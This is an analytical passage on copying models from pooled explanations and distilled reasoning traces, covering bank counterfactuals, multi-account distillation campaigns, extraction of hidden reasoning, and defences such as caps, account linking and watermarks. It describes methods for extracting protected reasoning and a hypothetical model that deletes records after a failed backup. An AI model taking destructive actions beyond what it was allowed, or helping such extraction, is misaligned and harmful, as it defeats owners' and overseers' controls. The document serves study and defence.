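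If the bank releases only decisions, the attacker can find each boundary point by repeated halving, which takes about ten applications. A linear rule with 87 features would therefore take roughly 870 applications to copy, compared with 87 exact counterfactuals from varied applicants, so each counterfactual letter saves the attacker about ten applications. Whether this matters depends on how difficult or expensive it is to apply. A rival that has to invent a plausible person each time might be deterred by 870 applications but not by 87, while the difference would hardly matter to a company that can query a model automatically for a fraction of a cent.

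This also limits what an owner gains from partial measures. In Magara and colleagues' tests on the crop model, withholding bin edges cut the AUTOLYCUS attack's score from 80.4 to 39.5 per cent. An owner who tested only that attack would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

### Queries divided among accounts

An attacker who needs 1,000 queries to copy a model can send ten from each of 100 accounts. The copy comes out the same, since training uses the answers regardless of which account received them. When each query depends on earlier answers, as in a binary search, someone has to coordinate the accounts, which is easy for one actor who controls them all but harder for a loose group of strangers.

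Any result for one attacker with a given number of queries therefore also holds for a group that sends the same number in total, as long as the owner gives every account the same model and the same kind of explanation. This applies to the experiments above, even though their designers had a single attacker in mind. Ten gradients could come from ten accounts that each sent one query. MEGEX's 2.5 million queries could come from 100 accounts that each sent 25,000, or from 10,000 accounts that each sent 250.

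An attacker can open accounts for almost nothing on a service that asks only for an email address, but each account is expensive at a bank that checks identity documents and credit files. Using 100 false identities at the bank would also expose the attacker to prosecution for fraud.

### Letters from real applicants

The experiments are much weaker evidence of what refused applicants could learn by comparing their letters. In all 13 extraction studies that Oksuz and colleagues review, the attacker sends the queries. The only attacks in their review that use explanations the owner had given to other people are ones that reconstruct someone's private record. None of the 13 studies measures how well ordinary recipients could copy the model from the explanations of their own cases.

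The census experiment with counterfactuals comes closest to such a test. The attacker trained a copy of the model on points generated from general knowledge of the population, without aiming each query at the boundary. A thousand such points somewhat resemble a thousand unselected people. But the attacker combined values without regard to which ones occur together, so the points may have covered unusual cases that no real group would include. The service also gave exact counterfactuals for points on both sides of the boundary, whereas a lender explains only its refusals.

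In theoretical work, Otto and colleagues ask what people can deduce from a linear model's decisions when they cannot choose the cases. Many different linear rules may fit the known decisions. If all of them would refuse a new applicant, anyone who knows those decisions can deduce her refusal without asking the bank. Suppose the original toy bank, which considers only income and debts, approved someone with an income of $60,000 and debts of $20,000, and refused someone with $50,000 and $25,000. The step from the first person to the second crossed the boundary between approval and refusal, and continuing in the same direction cannot cross a straight boundary again. Another step of the same size and direction leads to an income of $40,000 and debts of $30,000, so the bank must refuse that person too.

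In general, a refusal is certain for any applicant x that can be written as

x = Σ uᵢxᵢ (over refused people) − Σ uⱼxⱼ (over approved people)

where the u's are zero or positive, and those for refused people add up to exactly 1 more than those for approved people. In the example they are 2 and 1. A computer can check this condition quickly even for large groups. Exact counterfactuals settle many more cases. If the bank tells Ana the nearest point at which it would approve her, it also tells her that it would refuse everyone whose finances are closer to hers than that point is.

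These results give a test for each new applicant, but how many applicants' decisions they settle depends on who has shared a letter. Real groups leave out some kinds of applicants. The volunteers who sent their credit reports to OpenSCHUFA came mainly from certain social groups, and members of a forum for refused borrowers would have few approvals to compare with. Magara and colleagues' results indirectly suggest how much such gaps might matter. Fidelity fell by 9.3 points on average when the attacker's starting examples came from only about two-thirds of the classes, and by 20.2 when they came from roughly a third. Applicants would probably lose more, because they cannot invent new inputs to explore the missing regions, as that attacker could.

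A copy with gaps may still be enough for a competing lender, which only needs accurate predictions about real people. If the lender collected letters from a few thousand real applicants, its copy would be most reliable for people like them, who are also its potential customers. The copy would be less useful to someone looking for a loophole, since loopholes often involve profiles that few honest applicants have.

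How much people can learn by pooling their letters probably depends more on what the letters contain than on how many people share them. A large bank quickly refuses 87 varied people, which would be enough to recover the linear rule if each letter gave an exact counterfactual. If the letters list only a few reasons, thousands of people might compare them and learn which features matter but still be unable to predict a borderline decision. This is an inference from the algebra and from experiments on a different problem. Training a copy of the model on simulated refusal letters from a public loan dataset would be an easy way to test it.

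### What others can do with a copy

People who pool explanations to copy a model, an attack called extraction, may also make other attacks easier. Duddu and colleagues predict when this will happen by listing what each attack produces and what it needs. They expect collusion to help when one attack produces something another needs. For example, attackers who want to learn about the training data need a model that behaves like the target to practise on. They normally have to train a poor substitute from their own data, but extraction can give them a closer copy.

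They tested the prediction on a dataset of celebrity photographs. The attacker wanted to know whether the training images were 45 per cent men and 55 per cent women or the reverse. With practice models trained independently of the target, the attacker was right 70 per cent of the time, though results varied widely between runs. With practice models copied from the target, the attacker was right 98 or 99 per cent of the time, depending on whether the copies had the same internal design as the original. A company might regard the make-up of its training data as confidential, and the make-up of a hospital's data could reveal what kinds of patients it treats.

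The copies in this test came from the target's ordinary outputs, so the experiment does not measure what explanations would have added. The method also identifies cases where collusion is pointless. An attacker who already has the model's internal parameters gains nothing from someone else's copy, and one with full access to the training data does not need a partner to reconstruct it. Anyone who has recovered some of the training records can also use them as inputs to make a better copy.

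## Pooled reasoning from language models

Someone who copies a large language model usually wants its skills, such as writing software, whereas someone who copies a credit model wants the same decisions. The copied language model can word its answers differently, so fidelity matters less than how well it does on tests of those skills. Reasoning traces are unusually good material for teaching them.

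The toy bank rents its language model from a provider. In its reasoning trace, the model recommended refusing a loan because the applicant's debts were half of income and the policy allowed 40 per cent. If the bank raised the limit to 55 per cent last month, a loan officer who reads the trace will see that the model applied the old limit. She could not have learned this from the output "Refuse" alone.

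A rival developer can use the same trace as a worked example for its own model. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the student model repeatedly predicts the next word of the teacher model's text and the training program adjusts the student's parameters after each mistake. Including the trace trains the student on the steps between the application and the answer, which it would have to work out itself if the text were just "Refuse". OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes traces as especially valuable training data because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out.

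Traces are also easier to combine than refusal letters. Ana, Ben and Carla had to guess the form of the bank's rule and solve for its weights. A developer only has to put the traces in one file and train a model on them, whichever accounts they came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the copy's skills depend partly on how many outputs the copier can obtain and how much computing power is available for training.

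### What customers see instead

Providers of the most capable models now mostly withhold the exact trace and give customers a summary instead. For the bank, the summary might read "Compared the applicant's debts with the policy limit and recommended refusal." This omits the 40 per cent figure, so the loan officer would have no chance to notice the mistake.

Some services also send the customer an unreadable stand-in for the full trace. A model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so the trace has to be available when the next request arrives. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that OpenAI encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the customer's software, which returns it with each request so that OpenAI does not have to store it. Anthropic's model Claude returns a "thinking signature", which Anthropic's service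 uses to look up the original trace.

A summary may still teach a student model a lot. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, trained students of several sizes on full traces and on shortened versions of them. Full traces gave the highest accuracy every time, but students trained on shortened ones kept up to 96 per cent of it. The researchers shortened the traces to make training cheaper, so they tried to keep the useful steps. A provider that wants to frustrate copying can leave out more, but its customers are then told less. Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, treat this as a general trade-off, because outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate.

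Customers can also ask a model to show its reasoning in its answer. A pupil learning algebra needs to see the working, so a provider that refused to show any would have a much worse product. Working written on request may differ from the model's hidden trace, but a student model can learn from either.

### The campaigns as the companies describe them

Most of the public evidence about attempts to collect this material comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models were the targets. In February 2026 OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

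Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese developers. DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but it was among the most directly concerned with reasoning, because its prompts asked Claude to write out step by step how it might have reached an answer it had already completed.

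Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports larger numbers. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. It accuses Alibaba of making Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and training its own Qwen models on the result. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

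At the end of September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort, begun in early July, to extract the reasoning traces OpenAI withholds, which it calls protected reasoning. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI logged 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users and described the requests as "not necessarily successful". It later found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

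Dividing requests by accounts shows how thinly an actor can spread coordinated querying. The figures are approximate.

| Episode | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers, February total | 16 million | 24,000 | Not stated | 670 | Not known |
| Alibaba on its busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 | 860 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 270 | 13 |
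| Moonshot's relayed requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 56 | 6 |
| Extraction attempts on OpenAI, 24–25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

A programmer using an AI assistant at work can easily send more than six requests in a morning, so the volume of an average account in the last two rows would not look unusual. At two requests per account per day, a campaign could collect a million traces in a month with about 17,000 accounts, if every request succeeded. Anthropic says a single reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

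The OpenAI row probably understates those accounts' activity, because it includes only requests that matched an extraction pattern and the same users may have sent many others. The averages also don't show whether some accounts were much busier than the rest.

The totals do not reliably show how many traces anyone obtained. An exchange is a question and an answer, and many of those counted were ordinary coding work or requests for Claude to grade another model's answers. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges in ten days of June to the Chinese developer Zhipu, but Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already collected.

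### Customers who pooled without knowing it

In several of these cases, the people who wrote the questions had no part in any plan to copy a model. Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi model. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently sent their requests to Claude, showed them Claude's replies and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing the same with selected users of certain programming tools. Anthropic says Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model but saved their sessions and later ran them through Claude.

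Other material came from intermediaries. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors. The vendors had got them from services that gave people access to Claude and logged their conversations. Anthropic believes that MiniMax set up its own reselling service, through a shell company, to gather such conversations.

The inputs here are like those in passive pooling, since each customer asked about their own work. Ordinary cases are an inefficient way to find a credit model's decision boundary, but they may be close to ideal for copying a language model, because they are examples of the tasks that the copy's future users will want done. If Anthropic's account is right, at least four developers put effort into getting them. Passive pooling may therefore be a much greater danger to the owner of a language model than to a lender.

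The relaying also harmed customers, whose conversations contained names, email addresses and company data. In one conversation, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned enterprise exposed internal code and working login credentials to an American company without knowing he was using its model.

### How far outsiders can check the claims

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns "with high confidence", citing matching internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. In one campaign, the request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is reasonable, but outsiders cannot examine it because it depends on Anthropic's own logs.

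OpenAI was more tentative, attributing a core cluster of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot but leaving open whether a single actor was behind all of it. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Tom's Hardware adds that OpenAI did not give a success rate or the number of users connected to Moonshot.

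Anthropic and OpenAI both compete with the companies they accuse. In its February post, Anthropic also cites the campaigns to argue for US restrictions on chip exports, which would hold back the same competitors. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that three US agencies, including the FBI, have since made similar accusations. In a joint advisory on 8 September, they accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, which they called the "critical core" of the companies' model development. The advisory lends some support to Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims, but it may rest partly on the same evidence, because both companies pass their findings to the authorities.

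China's commerce ministry has replied that such accusations have no factual or legal basis and has threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese AI companies, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* ("Anthropic found 5,380 fictitious accounts"). In July, after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to make Kimi K3, the company responded more narrowly, denying that K3 came from distillation. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers thought the American claim lacked evidence and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

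Anthropic's September report does not settle the argument about K3, because the relayed requests it describes went overwhelmingly to Opus, a different model from Fable. Moonshot's denial does not address the September report, which came later and covers the collection of exchanges as well as their use.

According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, researchers found a way to recover hidden reasoning from several American providers' models, which the providers have since blocked. The researchers also reported that K3 produced strikingly similar text for some prompts, but cautioned that this "cannot causally establish distillation". A DeepSeek model in the same comparison did not resemble Claude Opus, but this does little to clear DeepSeek, because a model trained before a distillation campaign would show no trace of it.

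### OpenAI's test of what traces add

The campaigns suggest that some developers value reasoning traces, but they do not show how much difference the traces make. In an internal study that it described in November 2026, OpenAI tried to measure how much more cyber-attack ability a student model gains from the teacher's exact traces than from what customers can already see.

Each training run started from the same pretrained student, so differences in the results should reflect the training material. The teacher had worked on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One group of students learned from the teacher's final answers, summaries of its reasoning, and records of how it used software tools, while the other learned from the exact traces. OpenAI then tested the students on cybersecurity benchmarks.

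After supervised fine-tuning, students trained on the exact traces usually did better. OpenAI then trained the students further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces whatever led to success. This narrowed the advantage. Okdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* ("OpenAI says people are trying to copy its models' internal reasoning") reports that the exact-trace student then stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing OpenAI tested, and that with less computing, the student trained on ordinary visible material did better.

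Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* makes clear that the computing in question is what the student model may use while working on a task. One possible explanation is that a student trained on exact traces learns to reason at length, so it does badly when it has to stop early and well when it has room to finish. The other student may develop its own methods through reinforcement learning.

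OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber-attack skills. The fine-tuning result supports this for a copier that can only fine-tune. A copier that can also use reinforcement learning seems to lose less by working from visible material. But the remaining advantage may matter more than it first appears to, because people attempting a difficult attack would probably give the model as much computing power as they could.

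The comparison is close to the measure of marginal leakage that Oksuz and colleagues recommend, since OpenAI changed the explanation and kept the student the same. However, the students without exact traces still had summaries, so the study estimates what exact traces add to summaries, not how much a copier would lose if providers withheld the summaries too. It also covers a single field and does not show how many traces a copier needs. Press accounts give the direction of each difference but not its size, which makes it hard to judge how much the explanations affect a student's ability.

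OpenAI has a commercial interest in the finding, but two other sources support it. Griot and colleagues also found that full traces were best and that shorter versions came fairly close. Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training language models at the Chinese company ByteDance, said in December 2026 that a few trillion words or word fragments of good distilled data quickly make a model much better. His talk appears in IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* ("ByteDance's Zhu Wenjia responds on why Seed does not distil").

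Zhu said ByteDance has decided against distillation because the quick improvement hides whether a team's own earlier training was any good, so the team learns less from its work. He also expects traces to lose value as training material, because models will do more of their reasoning in internal calculations that nobody can read as text. If he is right, hiding traces will protect owners less over time, and showing them will help customers less.

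### Should customers see the reasoning they pay for?

Customers pay for a model's reasoning traces, the text it generates while reasoning, even when they cannot read them. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to this and argues that customers also need the traces to supervise models that work on their own. He concedes that traces are not completely reliable, but says they are often the first sign that an autonomous process is going wrong, and that without them it may run for longer before anyone notices.

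Suppose the bank has a model tidy its customer database overnight. Partway through, the model writes in its reasoning trace, "The backup failed. Deleting the old records anyway will finish the task on time." An engineer or a monitoring program that saw this could stop the model before it deleted anything. A summary such as "Checked the backup and removed old records" would not alert them to the problem, and the final report would arrive after the records had been deleted.

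In the United States, the bank must also give accurate reasons to applicants it refuses. When the provider shows the bank only a summary, the bank has to trust that the summary includes every factor that mattered.

Owners have commercial reasons to hide reasoning traces, in addition to their concern about copies without safeguards. Hidden traces are harder for competitors to train on, and customers cannot use the reasoning they paid for to train a small, cheap model. Hiding traces also makes it harder for customers to leave. Another provider's model cannot read the encrypted reasoning, so a customer who switches in the middle of a long task has to start again.

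A commercial motive does not make the safety argument wrong, and some people regard the commercial loss as a public concern. An analysis in Just Security, a US journal of law and policy, argues that Chinese developers erode the economic basis of American leadership in AI when they take capabilities without paying for the computing, engineering and safety work behind them. Others see distillation as normal and useful. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta has its own interest in open models, called it "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works" and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage, the Indian Express reports.

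Anthropic argues that reasoning skill is general. It says its own research shows that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, an owner cannot separate harmless traces from harmful ones by topic, and safety alone could be a reason to withhold even the traces about the bank's own loans.

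OpenAI's study supports this only in part. Its student models learned from legitimate tasks and got better at cyber-attack benchmarks, but those tasks, writing code and defending software, are closely related to attacking it. The study does not show that traces from unrelated work, such as reviewing loans, would have the same effect. Training student models on such traces and giving them the same cybersecurity tests would test this directly. A clear negative result would greatly weaken the case for hiding every trace from every customer.

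Owners could also show full traces to customers they have identified and bound by contract. This would suit the bank, but the traces could still leak through any service between the bank and the provider, as happened with the conversations that SenseTime bought. Independent evaluators may see more than customers do, but an evaluator who examined the model earlier cannot stop it from later deleting the bank's records. The provider could monitor the trace on the bank's behalf, but it often would not know what the bank had allowed the model to do.

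## Whether colluding recipients can be detected or deterred

An owner that has to release some explanations can still try to control the recipients by capping what each account receives, looking for accounts that work together, marking explanations so it can recognise them later, or threatening to sue.

### Caps on each account

If the toy bank's model has 87 features and the bank discloses only its decisions, copying the model takes about 870 applications. With a limit of ten applications per account, the attacker needs 87 accounts. Lowering the limit to one raises that to 870, but it also prevents an honest applicant who mistypes her income from correcting it.

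An attacker who needs N requests under a cap of q requests per account has to open N/q accounts, so the attack costs N/q times the price of an account. If a convincing false identity costs $200, the copy would cost $17,400 under a cap of ten, but the same cap achieves little where accounts are free.

For language models, a usage cap low enough to stop a campaign spread across many accounts would also block legitimate customers, because each of the campaign's accounts may be no busier than a customer's. Anthropic caps usage by persistent abusers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, but it has to identify them first.

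### What a group could have learned

In *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, Kesarwani and colleagues proposed a monitor that estimates how much users have learned about a model instead of counting their requests. In one version, the monitor trains a decision tree on the answers a user has received, then measures how much that tree reveals about the original model's outputs. For a group suspected of colluding, it combines all the members' answers.

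The other version uses only the ranges that each user has seen in each leaf. Suppose the leaf that the two mortgage brokers saw really covers incomes from $30,000 to $70,000 with debts from $10,000 to $50,000. Each broker's square covers about 6 per cent of the leaf, but together they can infer 37.5 per cent of it. A monitor that added their separate shares would report only a third of the area they can infer.

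Checking every possible group quickly becomes impractical, since 1,000 customers can form about 8 trillion groups of five. A monitor could build a group one user at a time, always adding whoever increases the group's coverage most, but it might overlook two brokers who know little separately and a lot together. It could also treat all customers as one group. But at a large bank that sends exact counterfactuals, the alarm might go off on the first day and stay on, which wouldn't help identify colluders.

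An estimate of how many applicants would have to share their letters to reconstruct the bank's rule is more useful before the bank decides what to send. The bank should change its letters if any three applicants could reconstruct the rule, but it can probably tolerate some sharing if it would take 5,000.

For a language model, the equivalent would be to train a student model on everything a cluster of accounts received and then test its skills, which would be expensive to repeat for every suspicious cluster. The figures Anthropic and OpenAI have published count accounts, requests and extracted text, so they give only a rough idea of what the copiers gained. Both companies put much of their effort into finding out which accounts belong together.

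### Finding accounts that belong together

Anthropic linked the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek through identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Moonshot's accounts were harder to link because they were of different types and reached Claude by several routes. Resellers make linking accounts even harder by mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

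The wording of requests also provides evidence. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is collecting training data. OpenAI used similar evidence to link the users who made extraction requests in July to a much larger cluster.

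The Tribune reports that OpenAI had fully disrupted that campaign by 28 July, four weeks after it began and three days after its busiest period. Anthropic has sometimes banned accounts less than two hours into a campaign, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* ("Anthropic thinks it has found out how to protect Claude from its copiers"). Speed matters because a ban does not recover what the accounts have already collected. Anthropic says that Zhipu took cyber capabilities from American models to develop GLM-5.3, and closing Zhipu's accounts now would not change that model, which a US government centre rated the most cyber-capable that anyone can download.

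Okdiario reports that OpenAI acts against the whole network of accounts once it confirms a violation. In 2026, OpenAI has taken action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. These totals are hard to interpret because resellers replace banned accounts with new ones. A high count could mean that OpenAI is catching most of the campaigns or that the same few actors keep coming back.

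Linking colluding recipients also depends on what passes through the owner's service. Ana, Ben and Carla applied to the toy bank under their real identities, from different homes and with different incomes. If they compare their letters in person, the bank has no evidence of it.

### Offices and audits that look like campaigns

A consultancy might have 300 analysts who share an internet address and a company payment card, and software that puts the same instruction before every question. It would match several of the signs that Anthropic looks for. The owner can reduce the risk of wrongly flagging the consultancy by checking whether the questions follow the work of different clients, or by asking the consultancy. A careful reseller could imitate some of this, so the owner would still miss some resellers and flag some legitimate customers.

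Some customers have permission to distil. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI and other developers offer tools that let businesses train custom versions of their models. Requests from an authorised project may look much like those from a forbidden one.

A collective audit is harder to distinguish from an attack. Suppose volunteers want to know whether a tenant-screening model discriminates. They invent pairs of applicants who differ only in ethnicity and submit them from many accounts, because the company might give a known auditor unusually fair answers. Their requests are coordinated, repetitive and aimed at one feature of the model. A rival trying to learn how the model treats that feature could send the same requests. The company cannot see what each group does with the answers, which is where they differ. It may also prefer not to find out, since suspending the accounts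 would stop an embarrassing investigation.

Detection therefore hinders audits that choose their inputs much more than audits that pool genuine letters, as OpenSCHUFA did with credit reports. A regulator could help by keeping a confidential register of audit accounts and reviewing any suspension of those accounts. The regulator would have to check who was applying, because a rival could register too.

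### Identity checks and shared warnings

Identity checks make accounts harder to obtain, which makes caps more effective. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says fraudsters exploited most. Genuine students, independent researchers and small firms bear most of the inconvenience, and some may lack the paperwork that a large company can provide.

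These checks are least effective against resellers, because a provider can confirm that a reseller is a registered company without learning who its customers are. The checks also do nothing about people like Ana, whose identity the bank has already checked.

Providers can detect more campaigns by sharing indicators, the technical signs of a campaign, because an actor that divides its requests among five companies may look insignificant to each of them. Anthropic shares indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI shared its findings about the July campaign through the Frontier Model Forum and government channels, according to Tom's Hardware, and worked with outside providers to disrupt accounts that had accessed its models through their services.

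When providers share indicators, mistakes do more harm to honest customers. If one provider wrongly linked the consultancy to a campaign, several others might suspend it at once without being able to say why. Volunteers auditing one company could similarly lose access to its competitors. Providers could limit the damage by letting indicators expire and passing on corrections when a customer wins an appeal.

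### What the companies have measured

Anthropic and OpenAI have also tried to make hidden reasoning harder to extract, regardless of how many accounts an attacker has. In one extraction method, an attacker copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out. Researchers found they could also give a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same provider, which wrote it out in plain text. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of a similar attack using Claude's thinking signatures. Accounts could pool reasoning this way even if none of them had been able to read it before.

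OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models tie each piece of hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, the service discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protection cannot read the hidden reasoning. OpenAI also trains the models to refuse extraction requests and uses classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to check inputs and outputs. O'Shei notes that these checks cover the instructions a model sends to other software, where it might otherwise leak its reasoning. Anthropic has restricted how reasoning can be moved between accounts and added its own two-stage classifier.

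The companies report the following results.

| Company | Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasoning text extracted by distillers | Not stated | 90 to 99% less |
| OpenAI | Success of test attacks on reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI | Success of test attacks on reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Anthropic bases its estimate on real campaigns. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 12 October 2026) attributes it to "early evidence". The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives the same result as "10 to 100 times lower", counted in reasoning tokens (words or parts of words).

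The main difficulty is that Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If distillers switched to a method it had not discovered, its count would fall even if they collected as much as before. The estimate also leaves out distillation from Claude's ordinary answers. Clubic reports that Anthropic does not know how long the protections will withstand new techniques.

OpenAI instead measured the average success rate of attacks that it ran itself. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* ("OpenAI reports progress on protection against distillation"), six models acted as attackers without access to the target's internals, and the results combine all six. The attackers adapted to the target's replies, which makes this a harder test than a fixed list of prompts. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra under its original safeguards with GPT-6.2 Astra under updated ones, so the figures do not show how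 much of the improvement came from the new model and how much from the updated safeguards.

An attacker who keeps trying can collect a lot of material even at a low success rate. If attempts succeed independently, the attacker needs about two attempts per trace at a success rate of 54 per cent and 500 at 0.2 per cent. But an attacker would now target reasoning from the current request, where the rate is 0.9 per cent and each trace takes about 111 attempts. On that basis, the new protections multiply the attempts needed per trace by about 60, compared with the 270 that OpenAI's first pair of figures suggests. At one cent per attempt, the price of a million traces would rise from about $19,000 to $1.1 million.

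That might deter a small company, but probably not a large developer. The calculation would also be too optimistic if an attacker found one prompt that worked reliably, because thousands of accounts could use it until OpenAI noticed.

Anthropic has made failed attempts more expensive by charging for some of the requests it blocks, even when it gives no answer. Under this policy, in force since 24 September, honest customers may also pay for requests blocked by mistake. Anthropic claims that its classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. If one request in a thousand were an attack, and a classifier caught every attack but also flagged 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, about half the requests it blocked would be legitimate. Some developers have also had to change their software to fit the new restrictions on reasoning. Anthropic loses revenue too, since it says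 it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

All these figures are self-reported, and they concern the extraction of reasoning, not how well either company finds colluding accounts. To measure detection, an owner could hire testers to run a campaign through a few thousand accounts without telling its monitoring staff. It could then count how many of the accounts the staff found, how long it took and how many honest customers they suspended.

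### Marks that identify a copy

An owner that cannot detect collusion may still be able to recognise a model trained on the shared explanations. In *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations*, Guo, Choudhury and colleagues (2024) make small changes to counterfactuals so that a model trained on them carries a detectable mark. For example, if the toy bank would approve an applicant once her debts fell to $20,000, it might tell her $19,900 instead. The advice still works, and she is unlikely to mind the difference.

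Their program, CFMark, chooses the changes by simulating the theft. It trains a copy on the marked counterfactuals and adjusts the marks until the copy is more confident about the marked points than about the original ones, while limiting how differently the owner's model responds to the two. An early version wrongly flagged too many models that weren't copies, so CFMark also trains models without the marks and avoids changes that would cause those models to be flagged.

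The owner can check a suspect model by submitting the marked and unmarked versions of many counterfactuals and comparing the model's confidence in each pair. If its confidence is consistently higher for the marked versions, by more than chance would explain, that is evidence that someone trained the model on them.

CFMark achieved an F1 score of about 0.89, which combines the share of copied models that the test flags with the share of flagged models that are copies. A test could get this score by flagging 89 of 100 copied models and 11 of 100 independent ones. If only 10 of 110 lenders had copied the bank's model, the same test would flag about 9 guilty lenders and 11 innocent ones, so a bank would need other evidence before it sued anyone.

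The marks slightly weaken the explanations. Guo and colleagues report that validity, the share of counterfactuals that would reverse the decision, falls by about 1.3 per cent. At that rate, roughly 13 in 1,000 applicants might follow the bank's advice and still not get the loan. The test also needs the suspect model's probabilities, which a rival lender has no reason to provide.

CFMark can show that someone used the bank's letters, but not who shared them. To identify the source, the bank would have to mark each recipient's material differently. Suppose it gives two auditors slightly different copies of a table of weights, with the weight on income set to 2.02 in one and 1.98 in the other. If a table with 2.02 turns up at a rival, the bank knows which auditor to question. But if the auditors average their copies, they get the true weight, 2.00. Averaging n copies reduces each recipient's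 mark to 1/n of its original strength. A single auditor could also remove the mark by rounding 2.02 to 2.

Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, found the same weakness in image-generating models. A developer can give each customer a slightly different copy of the model, so that every picture it makes carries the customer's fingerprint. But customers can collude by averaging the internal numbers of their copies, which takes almost no computation. The merged model still makes good pictures, but its fingerprint no longer closely matches that of any colluding customer and may even point to a customer who took no part.

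Their solution is to rearrange the inside of each copy without changing what it does, so that averaging copies no longer works. Suppose one copy multiplies a number by 1 and then by 2, while another multiplies it by −1 and then by −2. Both double the number. The average of the two copies multiplies it by 0 twice, so it is useless. In one test with Stable Diffusion v2, a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones rose from 23 to 79 when two protected copies were merged. Pictures from a single copy still revealed its owner's fingerprint, which could be read with over 99.5 per cent accuracy.

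This solution does not work for explanations, because a recipient reads the contents directly. If the bank reversed the sign of a weight in an auditor's table, the table would be false. Older fingerprinting methods use codes that let the owner identify colluders from a mixture of their copies. But these codes need many places to put marks, and a refusal letter may contain only two or three numbers. Individual marks therefore seem better suited to an auditor's long file than to an applicant's letter.

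A mark common to all the letters may be more robust. Applicants who pooled thousands of letters marked by CFMark would not dilute the mark with unmarked material, so a model trained on them might show stronger evidence of it. Rounding every figure to the nearest thousand dollars could still remove the mark.

### Contracts and trade secrets

An owner can forbid customers from sharing explanations or training models on them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that distillation campaigns often break such terms. If a customer breaks them, the owner can close the account. It can also claim damages if it can identify the customer and sue in a court whose judgments bind them. But someone who runs 5,000 false accounts expects to lose some of them, and a company in another country may have little fear of a lawsuit.

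A duty of confidence deters auditors better than it deters rejected applicants. A bank could use its application form to ban applicants from sharing explanations, but a court might well refuse to enforce the ban against someone who showed a legally required explanation to an adviser.

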